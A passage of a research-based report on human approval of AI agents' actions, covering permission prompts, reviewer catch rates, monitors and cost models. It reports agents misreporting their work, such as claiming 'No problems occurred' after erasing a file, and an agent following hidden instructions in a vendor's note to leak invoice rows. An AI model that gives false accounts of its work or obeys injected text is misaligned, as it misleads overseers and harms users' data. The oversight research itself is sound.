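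Work, an agent from the French company Mistral that operates a company's email and other tools, follows a simpler rule. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, it stops for approval before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an external system. The 200-action storage run would therefore have 80 stops: 50 for moving and renaming, 25 for deletions and 5 for changes of access. At 20 seconds each, the manager would spend about 27 minutes answering them, and would see the request to delete the invoices as one of the 80.

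These products mostly don't treat silence as approval. ChatGPT's cloud browser waits for an answer. When Claude Code runs unattended with its default settings, it refuses actions that need approval, as IMDA recommends. But OpenAI's older agent could sometimes continue when the user didn't give the feedback it had asked for, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

### What the user sees

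Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared 21 agent products, using public documentation up to April 2026. Fifteen of them could pause during a task for a person's decision. These six, drawn mostly from that survey, show how much the designs differ:

| Product | What the person approves | What triggers the request | What the person sees |
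| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | A terminal command | Each command | Little more than "Allow this action?" |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | A command or file edit | Most edits and commands | The command, or the old and new text of the file |
| Codex | An action outside the sandbox | Reaching the boundary | The command |
| Gemini CLI | An additional permission | The agent needs access it lacks | The command and an explanation of the risk |
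| Devin | The plan, then the finished code | Fixed points in the task | A summary of the plan, then the changed lines |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | The work at a checkpoint | Can include low confidence on the agent's part | The action and an explanation of the risk |

Wang and colleagues point out that the most informative approval prompts, such as those showing a plan or a list of changed lines, are less common. Most products ask about single commands and show one line of text, which a programmer may be able to judge but an office manager usually can't.

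Companies can use Microsoft Agent Framework to build agents that ask for help when their confidence falls below a threshold. This could catch low-confidence guesses, but not mistakes the agent makes with high confidence.

Approval prompts also differ in the answers they allow. LangChain, another toolkit, lets the reviewer edit an action before approving it, so the manager could change "delete" to "move to Archive". More often, products let the user approve all similar requests in future. OpenAI gives some personal accounts an "Always allow" button on the approval cards for connected apps, but doesn't offer it in workspaces managed by a company.

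Each lasting permission reduces the number of prompts, but few products help users withdraw permissions they no longer need. Wang and colleagues call the result "scope creep". A user who grants one permission for each new task could end up with an agent that rarely has to ask for approval, without ever having decided to allow this.

The survey rates approval during a task as strong on security but a heavy burden on the user. The security rating assumes that users refuse bad requests, but Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that users read the prompts. They compare the prompts to browser warnings, which they say users click through more than 90% of the time. Field data from Chrome and Firefox showed lower click-through rates.

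### 97% of prompts and 61% of plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans. Anthropic concludes that many users approve prompts by reflex, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A plausible explanation for the gap is that users pay closer attention to plans. A plan is written in ordinary prose and arrives when the user has just described the task and is thinking about it. Permission prompts can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work. The laboratory results on rare targets and competing tasks suggest that users would answer less carefully under those conditions.

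But a plan also gives the user more to disagree with. Suppose users object to 3% of the agent's individual choices, whether they see them in a prompt or in a plan. If a plan contains 16 independent choices, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 39%. Under these assumptions, the whole gap would appear even if users read prompts and plans with equal care.

Rejecting a plan also means something different from refusing a permission prompt. Users choose "No, keep planning" to ask for changes, so someone who likes the plan but wants a different file name may be counted as rejecting it. Refusing a permission prompt is more likely to mean that the action shouldn't happen. Anthropic doesn't report how many rejected plans needed only a small correction.

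High approval rates may also mean that nearly all the requests are safe. Codex has an optional automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, and OpenAI reports that it approves around 99% of the requests it receives. Those requests are to cross the sandbox boundary, so they are probably riskier than the average Claude Code prompt. The reviewer may have been wrong in some cases, but its record shows that approval rates this high can occur without fatigue. Planning may also make later prompts safer, because a user who corrects the plan removes some bad actions before the agent can request them.

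All three explanations are probably partly true, and the approval rate doesn't distinguish between them. In an Anthropic experiment, most of the 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command, which is better evidence of inattention. The gap between prompts and plans adds little further evidence of it.

Users could be rejecting many plans over style, so the 39% also does not show that plan approval prevents more harm.

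It would help to know how long users take to answer prompts, since nobody can read a 300-character command in half a second, and how often they reverse something they approved. Anthropic's post reports neither. Its figures also describe the product before auto mode became the default, when far more users were answering prompts for individual actions.

### Users who arrange not to be asked

Many Claude Code users had already removed a large share of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. That figure was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

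Some of these rules are much broader than they look. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python", for example, lets the agent run any code it writes, including code that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules like the Python one, which are nearly equivalent in practice.

It isn't clear whether those percentages refer to all active users or only to those with rules. If they refer to all active users, about 48% had given the agent nearly unlimited permission to run commands, which would be almost everyone who wrote a rule. If they refer only to users with rules, about 24% of all active users had done so.

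At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In those sessions, even a careful user catches almost none of the harmful actions that would otherwise have triggered a prompt.

Not all of these users were careless. Some may have run the agent on a virtual machine they could delete and recreate, while others may have worked on a computer that held the only copy of their files. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish between these cases.

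These choices also affect what the 97% means. A session without prompts contributes no approvals or refusals. If the people most inclined to approve everything turn prompts off, the figure reflects the more careful users who remain and understates how readily users in general let actions through. If users write rules mainly for routine commands, a larger share of the remaining prompts should deserve a refusal, which makes a 3% refusal rate a little more worrying.

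Approval prompts often include an option to stop future prompts. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a request to run one command can include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". OpenAI's approval card for connected apps can offer to approve the current action and all later low-risk ones. A user who is thinking about one action, probably in a hurry, can change how hundreds of others are handled with the same click. Users would be better able to decide on lasting permissions if the agent asked after finishing the task and listed what it had done.

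### How a command hides its effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information. These add up to 111, so six reports fall into both groups.

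A prompt can be uninformative because it shows a command but not its effect, which is what the user needs to know. The command `python3 setup.py` is short and familiar, but it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. Developers use `cargo build` to build a program, but if one of the program's components is malicious, the build can read the user's private login key, and the prompt will still show only `cargo build`.

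Long commands can make it hard for users to find the change they are approving. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it wrapped the edit in a script with error messages and a check of the result, so the user had to find the part that changed the file. The longest command Codex produced in their tests was 330 characters. The prompt for the one-word edit also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the command that made the edit. Choosing it would have approved other `sed -i` edits to any file.

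Even a simple deletion command can mislead a reviewer. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the shell expands an unquoted "~" to the path of that folder. A reviewer who knew about the file could easily have approved the command.

The researchers tested the problem with 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a tool that was supposed to check code for errors deleted source files. Claude Code ran the command without asking in ten cases and asked the user in one. Codex asked for permission to run the commands outside its sandbox, but its prompts named the command and didn't mention the damage, so the researchers counted its results as neither successes nor failures.

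They then ran Claude Code on YoloFS, a file system they built that lists the files each command changed and can undo the changes. The agent detected and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 cases. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the job. For example, it detected that a deployment script had copied the source folder and deleted the original, but considered this normal. YoloFS still did not apply those changes to the real files until the user accepted them.

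YoloFS moves the user's decision to the end of the work, when the display can show what the commands did. A manager who saw "412 changed files will be lost" could decide much better than one who saw the command to delete a folder. In 112 other tasks, each a single file operation, Claude Code stopped for the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about as often.

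That comparison leaves out the final review, which could take longer than the prompts it replaces. The tests also used a program to answer all the prompts. We don't yet know whether people would notice a deleted source folder in a long list of changes, and the pilots who overlooked errors on a crowded page give some reason to doubt it.

Some effects also can't wait until the end. If the agent has read a password, undoing its changes doesn't undo the read. YoloFS can therefore stop the agent before it opens a protected file and show the user which file it is. This prompt is easier to judge than a command because it names the file at risk.

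### What the damage reports leave out

In the file-damage study, automatic approval was more than twice as common as an uninformative prompt. One user of Cursor, another coding tool, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Reading prompts more carefully would have helped little, because the user had already disabled the protection.

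The 31 reports of uninformative prompts don't measure how often people approve requests without checking them. The study has no category for clear prompts that users approved without reading, and people may be reluctant to complain publicly about damage they approved. Claude Code appears in 97 of the reports of harm and Codex in 61, but these counts don't show which does more damage per task, because we don't know how much people use each product.

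The reports likely also omit damage that users never noticed. In 83% of the reports that show when users discovered the harm, they noticed it immediately, partly because people can't report damage they haven't found.

In 68% of the failures where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. A manager who read only the agent's closing summary, without checking its work, would have missed many of these failures.

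Among reports with a known outcome, 23% ended in total loss of the data and 17% in partial loss. These shares are a poor guide to the average mistake, because people are more likely to report losing their files than quickly restoring them from a backup.

Company records cover huge numbers of approvals but rarely show which approved actions did harm. Companies also decide what to publish. Anthropic released its figures in a post explaining why it was replacing most permission prompts with auto mode, so it had a reason to select figures that made prompts look ineffective. The figures may well be accurate, but a company defending its prompts could have chosen different ones from the same logs.

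A company could fill part of the gap by having experts examine a random sample of past requests, including what the approved ones did to the user's files. If 1% of requests are harmful, the experts would need to examine about 10,000 to find 100 harmful ones. At two minutes each, that would take one person about 330 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. A large company could afford this, but it would need users' permission to look at their files.

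## Experiments in which people approve an agent's actions

Experiments that plant harmful requests can measure the share that people catch, which product records don't include. In recent experiments with agents, that share has ranged from 14% to 76%.

### One dangerous command per session

In the largest of these experiments, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded each tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

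The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The software blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the software allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
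| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the software and the tester would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only 5% of the 116 it allowed, where refusals would have helped most. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116 commands instead of 6. Commands that get past the software are probably harder for people too, so a person may be an even weaker backup than the 13.6% suggests. Someone who saw only a few doubtful requests a day might do better than these testers, who answered every prompt, but Anthropic didn't test that.

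Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The software's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve things from the start, or may have had tasks on which the agent asked for approval more often. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

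Fatigue explains little of the overall failure, even if it caused the whole decline, because testers who had answered few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Shorter sessions or more breaks might therefore only bring the catch rate back up to 17%.

Some testers may have recognized the destructive command but not bothered to stop it because the environment existed only for the study, which would make them look worse than they are. Other features of the design probably made them look better than they are. They knew that someone was watching, the command was clearly dangerous, and it probably had little to do with what the agent was doing at the time. Real mistakes often fit the task, as deleting "Invoices_copy" fits a plan to remove duplicates. The 13.6% could therefore be too low for engineers guarding their own production database and too high for an office manager.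 It is also unclear how well the testers could read commands, since Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its post and "paid developers" in its chart caption.

The results don't include a false refusal rate for either the testers or the software. If the testers refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8. After 50 prompts it would be about 0.2, meaning they could barely distinguish the prompts they should refuse from ordinary ones. The software's 89% is hard to interpret without a false refusal rate, because a program that blocked everything would score 100%.

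Anthropic, which makes the software, designed the experiment and chose the commands. A slightly favourable choice of commands could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The 89% figure is easier to doubt, because other commands could have been much harder for the software.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

In Anthropic's experiment, the danger was visible in the prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) instead studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before.

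In the main example, an agent is reconciling a company's supplier invoices. The user has told it to give the outside auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note that the agent reads contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

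Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognize only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the request itself, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient. An agent that moves the payroll file into "Shared" and then opens that folder to a contractor also commits a cumulative violation.

In the experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each approved or denied 12 requests, for 960 decisions in total. Six of each person's requests were harmful. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of 12-step tasks.

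Each volunteer used one of four screens. The conventional screen showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of what the agent had done.

The fourth screen, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them. It quoted the user's restriction at the top and stated the consequence just above the buttons. In the invoice example, the statement began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The reviewer could open the logged events behind the statement, but the screen didn't indicate whether the action violated the restriction.

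| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Acceptable requests refused | d′ | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The d′ figures are calculated from the two columns before them. Volunteers with more information refused more requests of both kinds, but they were also better at telling harmful requests from acceptable ones.

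Giving people the facts accounted for nearly three-quarters of the drop in harmful approvals. The evidence that arranging those facts into a stated consequence also helps is weaker. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the stated consequence. Adjusting for differences between people and between scenarios gives an estimated reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Volunteers did make each decision about five seconds faster with the stated consequence than with the log.

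However, reviewing actions with the consequence stated took twice as long as with the conventional screen and felt much more demanding. Mistral's rule would stop the 200-action storage run 80 times, so reviewing at that pace would take about 44 minutes instead of 22. Reviewing only the 25 deletions would take the manager about 14 minutes instead of 7, and the extra time seems worthwhile to protect the only copy of the invoices.

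Volunteers did surprisingly well with the conventional screen. They saw neither the user's instruction nor the history, yet they refused 54 of 120 harmful requests. Even with the full log, people caught only 30 of 40 local violations. If the conventional group saw the same mix of requests and caught as many local violations, it must have refused 24 of 80 cumulative violations, or 30%, compared with 8% of acceptable requests. The short descriptions probably contained some clues. People might catch fewer violations with a prompt as bland as "send report.csv to the auditor".

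Stating the consequence made no difference for cumulative violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. The phrase "built from raw invoice rows" also describes a legitimate file of totals, so a better sentence would say whether the agent copied the rows or only added them up.

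The statements in the experiment were always correct, but a real product would need software to produce them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does without relying on the agent's account. When the agent writes a file, the monitor treats everything the agent read to make it as a source. In a separate test, the monitor detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. Without the record of sources, it detected 48 of the 80 cumulative violations.

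The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. For one agent, this cut the number of runs in which a harmful action took effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. In these tests, the attacks were scripted and the monitor had complete records of the agent's actions. When some records were missing, it detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations.

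### Faster checking and false confidence

A clearer screen can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

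The first study showed that people easily accept an agent's account of its own work. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two items.

In the second study, 12 people judged finished answers using different summaries. They caught 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which supports the comparison. A manager could approve the deletion of "Invoices_copy" for the same reason, since it is reasonable to compare two folders and delete the duplicate.

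For the third study, the researchers built a screen with a checklist of requirements, a list of assumptions, and links from each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this screen and four with a plain log. Half the answers were wrong. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the log. Accuracy was only slightly higher with the new screen, at 77.1% (37 of 48 judgments) compared with 72.9% (35 of 48) with the log.

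The published averages make it possible to work out where those two extra correct judgments came from:

| | Plain log | New screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new screen didn't help people catch any more wrong answers. With the log, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a company could have asked for a second opinion on approvals made with low confidence. With the new screen, that difference disappeared. People missed only 11 errors in each condition, so the size of the increase in confidence is very uncertain.

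The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a green check mark even if the agent had mistakenly reported meeting it. The consequence statements in the invoice experiment came from evidence independent of the agent's account. That could explain why they seemed to help more, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

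Participants' confidence was also a poor guide in a study of code review. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes wrote programs with a hidden defect. These programs passed the automatic checks, but participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

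The time participants spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect after they found it, so making everyone spend 10 minutes wouldn't necessarily produce the same result. Still, a company that wants to spot careless approvals would probably learn more from how long reviewers took than from how sure they felt.

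### Watching an agent use a screen

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how people supervise an agent while it works. They built 16 websites, each with a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked checkbox for sharing their data. Each of 22 participants used eight of the sites alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator using the other eight.

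Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as an objection. This was therefore mostly a veto.

People avoided the manipulation more often when they supervised the agent. The average across the 16 sites rose from 72% to 85%. The researchers write that supervision helped on 14 sites, but their results show an improvement on 10, no difference on 4, and a decline on 2.

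Much of this success may have belonged to the agent. When the researchers had earlier tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other 5. If the recordings matched those earlier runs, the averages for the two groups of sites are:

| Sites | People working alone | People supervising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 where the agent avoided the manipulation | 90% | 98% |
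| 5 where the agent stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

On the five sites where the agent needed a person's decision, supervisors avoided the manipulation only about half the time. People alone avoided it less often, but only about 11 people tried each site in each condition.

Every site contained a manipulation, so the study can't measure a false refusal rate. A participant who skipped every task would have scored 100%. Some participants skipped tasks as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Skipping protected them from manipulations they hadn't noticed, but it could also stop a lot of legitimate work.

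Participants also noticed manipulation less often when they supervised the agent. They reported none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunneling. Participants had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the website, and 13 of the 22 said they had to guess why it made its choices.

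A manager watching the storage agent compare "Invoices" with "Invoices_copy" would be looking at the right folders, but might not think to open the accountant's note in a third folder. A screen that follows the agent step by step makes it easy to miss relevant files elsewhere.

### Why people caught 45% in one experiment and 13.6% in another

With a conventional prompt, the volunteers in the invoice experiment caught 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The difference is surprising because Anthropic's command was clearly dangerous, while many of the requests in the invoice experiment were dangerous only in light of steps the volunteers couldn't see.

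A third experiment gave a result closer to the volunteers'. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action refused 60% of the actions that went beyond the request and 6% of those the task required.

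The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What participants were doing | Share of cases that were bad | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Coding, with prompts along the way | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional screen | Approving or denying requests | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, prompt for every action | Supervising a simulated day | 39% | 60% | 6% |
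| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, plain log | Judging finished answers | 50% | 54% | 8% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | Coding with an agent | 67%, half of them obvious | 39% | Not reported |

One likely explanation is that half the requests in the invoice experiment were harmful, which may have kept the volunteers alert. In laboratory searches, people became less willing to report a target when targets were rare.

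That change in willingness to refuse could account for the whole gap, so Anthropic's testers might have been just as good as the volunteers at telling harmful requests from acceptable ones. The volunteers with the conventional prompt had a d′, which measures that ability, of about 1.3. Someone with the same d′ who refused only 1% of acceptable requests would catch about 14% of harmful ones.

This reluctance makes sense when harm is rare. The volunteers refused 54 harmful requests and 10 acceptable ones. If 1% of requests were harmful and the volunteers kept the same habits, they would refuse about 18 acceptable requests for every harmful one. Most people doing real work would soon stop refusing so often.

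But no study has tested this explanation directly, and Yan's results give some reason to doubt that it is the full story. In a second version of that experiment, software handled the safest actions, so 70% of the remaining prompts were for bad actions. In a third, participants wrote their own rules for when the assistant could act, had to ask, or must never act, and 52% of the prompts were for bad actions. If frequent bad requests keep people alert, both groups should have caught a larger share of the bad actions they were asked about than the people who saw every action, who caught 60%. Instead, the group in the second version caught 54% and the group in the third caught 33%.

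The groups differed in other ways, however. People who had written rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and then they usually approved. Because bad requests were common in all three groups, Yan's results also provide little evidence about what happens when the share of bad requests falls from 50% to 1%.

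How people see their job may matter as much. The volunteers only had to approve or deny requests, while Anthropic's testers had code to finish. In flight simulations, Parasuraman found a similar contrast between people who only monitored and people who had other work.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence that frequent harm can fail to make people alert. In the experiment, 303 people each completed three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that an attacker had manipulated in every task. When the only warning was a notice at the start, participants later reported anything unusual in 8.6% of cases. An alert that interrupted their work when the agent's output looked suspicious raised this to 25%. People with professional expertise in the field did no better than others.

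The percentages don't measure how often people would catch an attack at an approval prompt, because these participants only reported what they had noticed. But every task contained an attack and people still missed them, which suggests that frequent harm alone doesn't keep reviewers alert. Reviewers also have to expect harm, and someone choosing a job candidate has little reason to expect it.

Alertness may also fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had produced an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the lower figure. Participants who hadn't yet seen an obvious failure resolved 39%. If a failure only makes people more alert for a while, the rate should fall back towards 39% as the effect wears off, so chance or differences between the people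 probably explain some of the drop.

Hossain and colleagues suggest varying the share of harmful requests in future studies. A direct test could give everyone the same prompts and instructions and vary only the share of harmful requests, either half or 1 in 100. If each person in the rare condition saw one harmful request, placed at random, about 160 people per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 45% to 30% in the share of harmful requests caught. At 16 seconds per prompt, each person in the rare condition would need less than half an hour.

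## Models of when a checkpoint is worth its cost

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts. A checkpoint that catches so few can still be worthwhile if the harm would be severe and the review takes little effort. Models that quantify both can show when a checkpoint is worthwhile and how far apart reviews should be. With an added assumption about fatigue, they can also show how asking for approval more often might make an agent less safe.

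### The break-even rule

If an agent's next action has a probability *q* of being harmful, and a harmful action would cause a loss *L*, the expected loss without a checkpoint is *q* · *L*. A reviewer with catch rate *h* reduces that expected loss by *q* · *h* · *L*.

The company pays *c* for the reviewer's time on every request. The reviewer also refuses some acceptable actions, at the false refusal rate *r*, and each of those refusals costs *D* in delayed or lost work. The checkpoint pays if

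*q* · *h* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) · *r* · *D*

Suppose, using made-up but plausible figures, that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and causes a loss of $20,000. Each review costs $0.50, and the reviewer refuses 3% of acceptable actions, at a cost of $10 per refusal. The checkpoint then costs about $0.80 per action. If the reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions, the checkpoint prevents $3.40 of expected loss per action and is clearly worth having. At a 5% catch rate it prevents $1.00, only about $0.20 more than it costs. If a proper reading took twice as long and cost $1.00, the checkpoint would lose money at the 5% rate.

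This rule compares the checkpoint only with letting the agent act freely. The company could also forbid the action, which prevents all the harm but costs $10 for every acceptable action. With the same figures, the expected costs per action are:

| Policy | Harm that gets through | Reviews and refusals | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let every action run | $20.00 | $0 | $20.00 |
| Reviewer who catches 5% | $19.00 | $0.80 | $19.80 |
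| Reviewer who catches 17% | $16.60 | $0.80 | $17.40 |
| Reviewer who catches 60% | $8.00 | $0.80 | $8.80 |
| Forbid the action | $0 | $9.99 | $9.99 |

A checkpoint would beat a ban only if the reviewer's catch rate were above 54%, so it can pass the break-even test and still be the wrong choice. In the storage example, the company could forbid deletion and have the agent archive duplicates instead, probably for far less than $10 a folder. A ban makes less sense when the action is the purpose of the task, because *D* is then much larger.

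*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces the standard, simpler version of the rule to work on forecasting from the 1970s. In this version, a review is worth its cost whenever the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss. With a $0.50 review and a $20,000 loss, the threshold is 1 in 40,000. This assumes that the reviewer catches every fault. For the reviewer who catches 5%, the threshold is about 1 in 1,250.

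*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also counts false alarms, but it describes the reviewer with a single accuracy figure. That figure would be misleading for an agent that rarely does harm. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time.

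The cost of a review also depends on what else the reviewer has to do. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a congestion cost to each minute of checking, because other tasks have to wait. A checkpoint that is worthwhile when few requests are waiting may not be when there are 40 others in the queue.

### Choosing which actions to review

The benefit of a review depends on the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the loss, so a company with few reviewers should rank actions by that product. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation of 120,000 actions, grouped into runs of 20 and repeated with 20 random seeds. Seriously harmful actions occurred in 14.75% of runs when the system chose what to check by the chance of failure alone, and in 7.02% when it also considered the consequences and the computation each kind of check required. Both methods used the same amount of computation.

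Most of the gain came from matching the check to the action. The system could try reversible changes in a sandbox and send irreversible ones to a person. When it could use only a general automatic check, the share of harmful runs rose to 15.53%.

The simulation assumed, however, that human approval catches 96% of errors. People in the agent experiments caught between 14% and 76%, and the automatic check in the simulation caught 58%. If a person caught only 17%, the automatic check would stop more errors for less money, and there would be no reason to ask for human approval. The result supports ranking actions by expected loss, but it doesn't show that a person should review the highest-ranked ones.

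*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a similar model to choose what share of an agent's actions to review. If errors don't spread, the company should review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise review none. If unreviewed errors cause further errors, reviewing only some actions can be best. In the paper's example, an agent whose expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost needs review on 22% of its actions, and an agent whose expected harm is 80% of the review cost needs it on 92%. This model also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they caught only 17% and errors didn't spread, the expected harm per action would have to be about six times the review cost to justify review.

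Ranking helps only if the system can tell risky cases from safe ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 750 audits of patient records, with a rule that sent some finished audits to a clinician. Two agents had almost the same accuracy alone, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, the first needed review on 39.2% of cases and the second on 29.6%. The second agent's stated confidence was probably a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

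The same reasoning applies to questions an agent asks before it acts. In the model in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent asks only if the answer is likely to improve its decision enough to justify the user's effort. By that standard, an approval request has no value if the user will approve it regardless of its content.

### How small risks add up

An agent may take hundreds of actions in a run, so even a small risk per action adds up. If each action has a chance *q* of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful action in *n* is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *q* is 0.1%, the chance over 500 actions is 39%.

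| Risk per action | 100 actions | 200 actions | 500 actions | 1,000 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | 87% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A reviewer who checks all 500 actions and catches 17% of the harmful ones lowers the chance of harm only from 39% to 34%. To lower it to about 10%, the reviewer would have to catch 80% of them.

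Real errors are not independent, though. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs, most of them with each step labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

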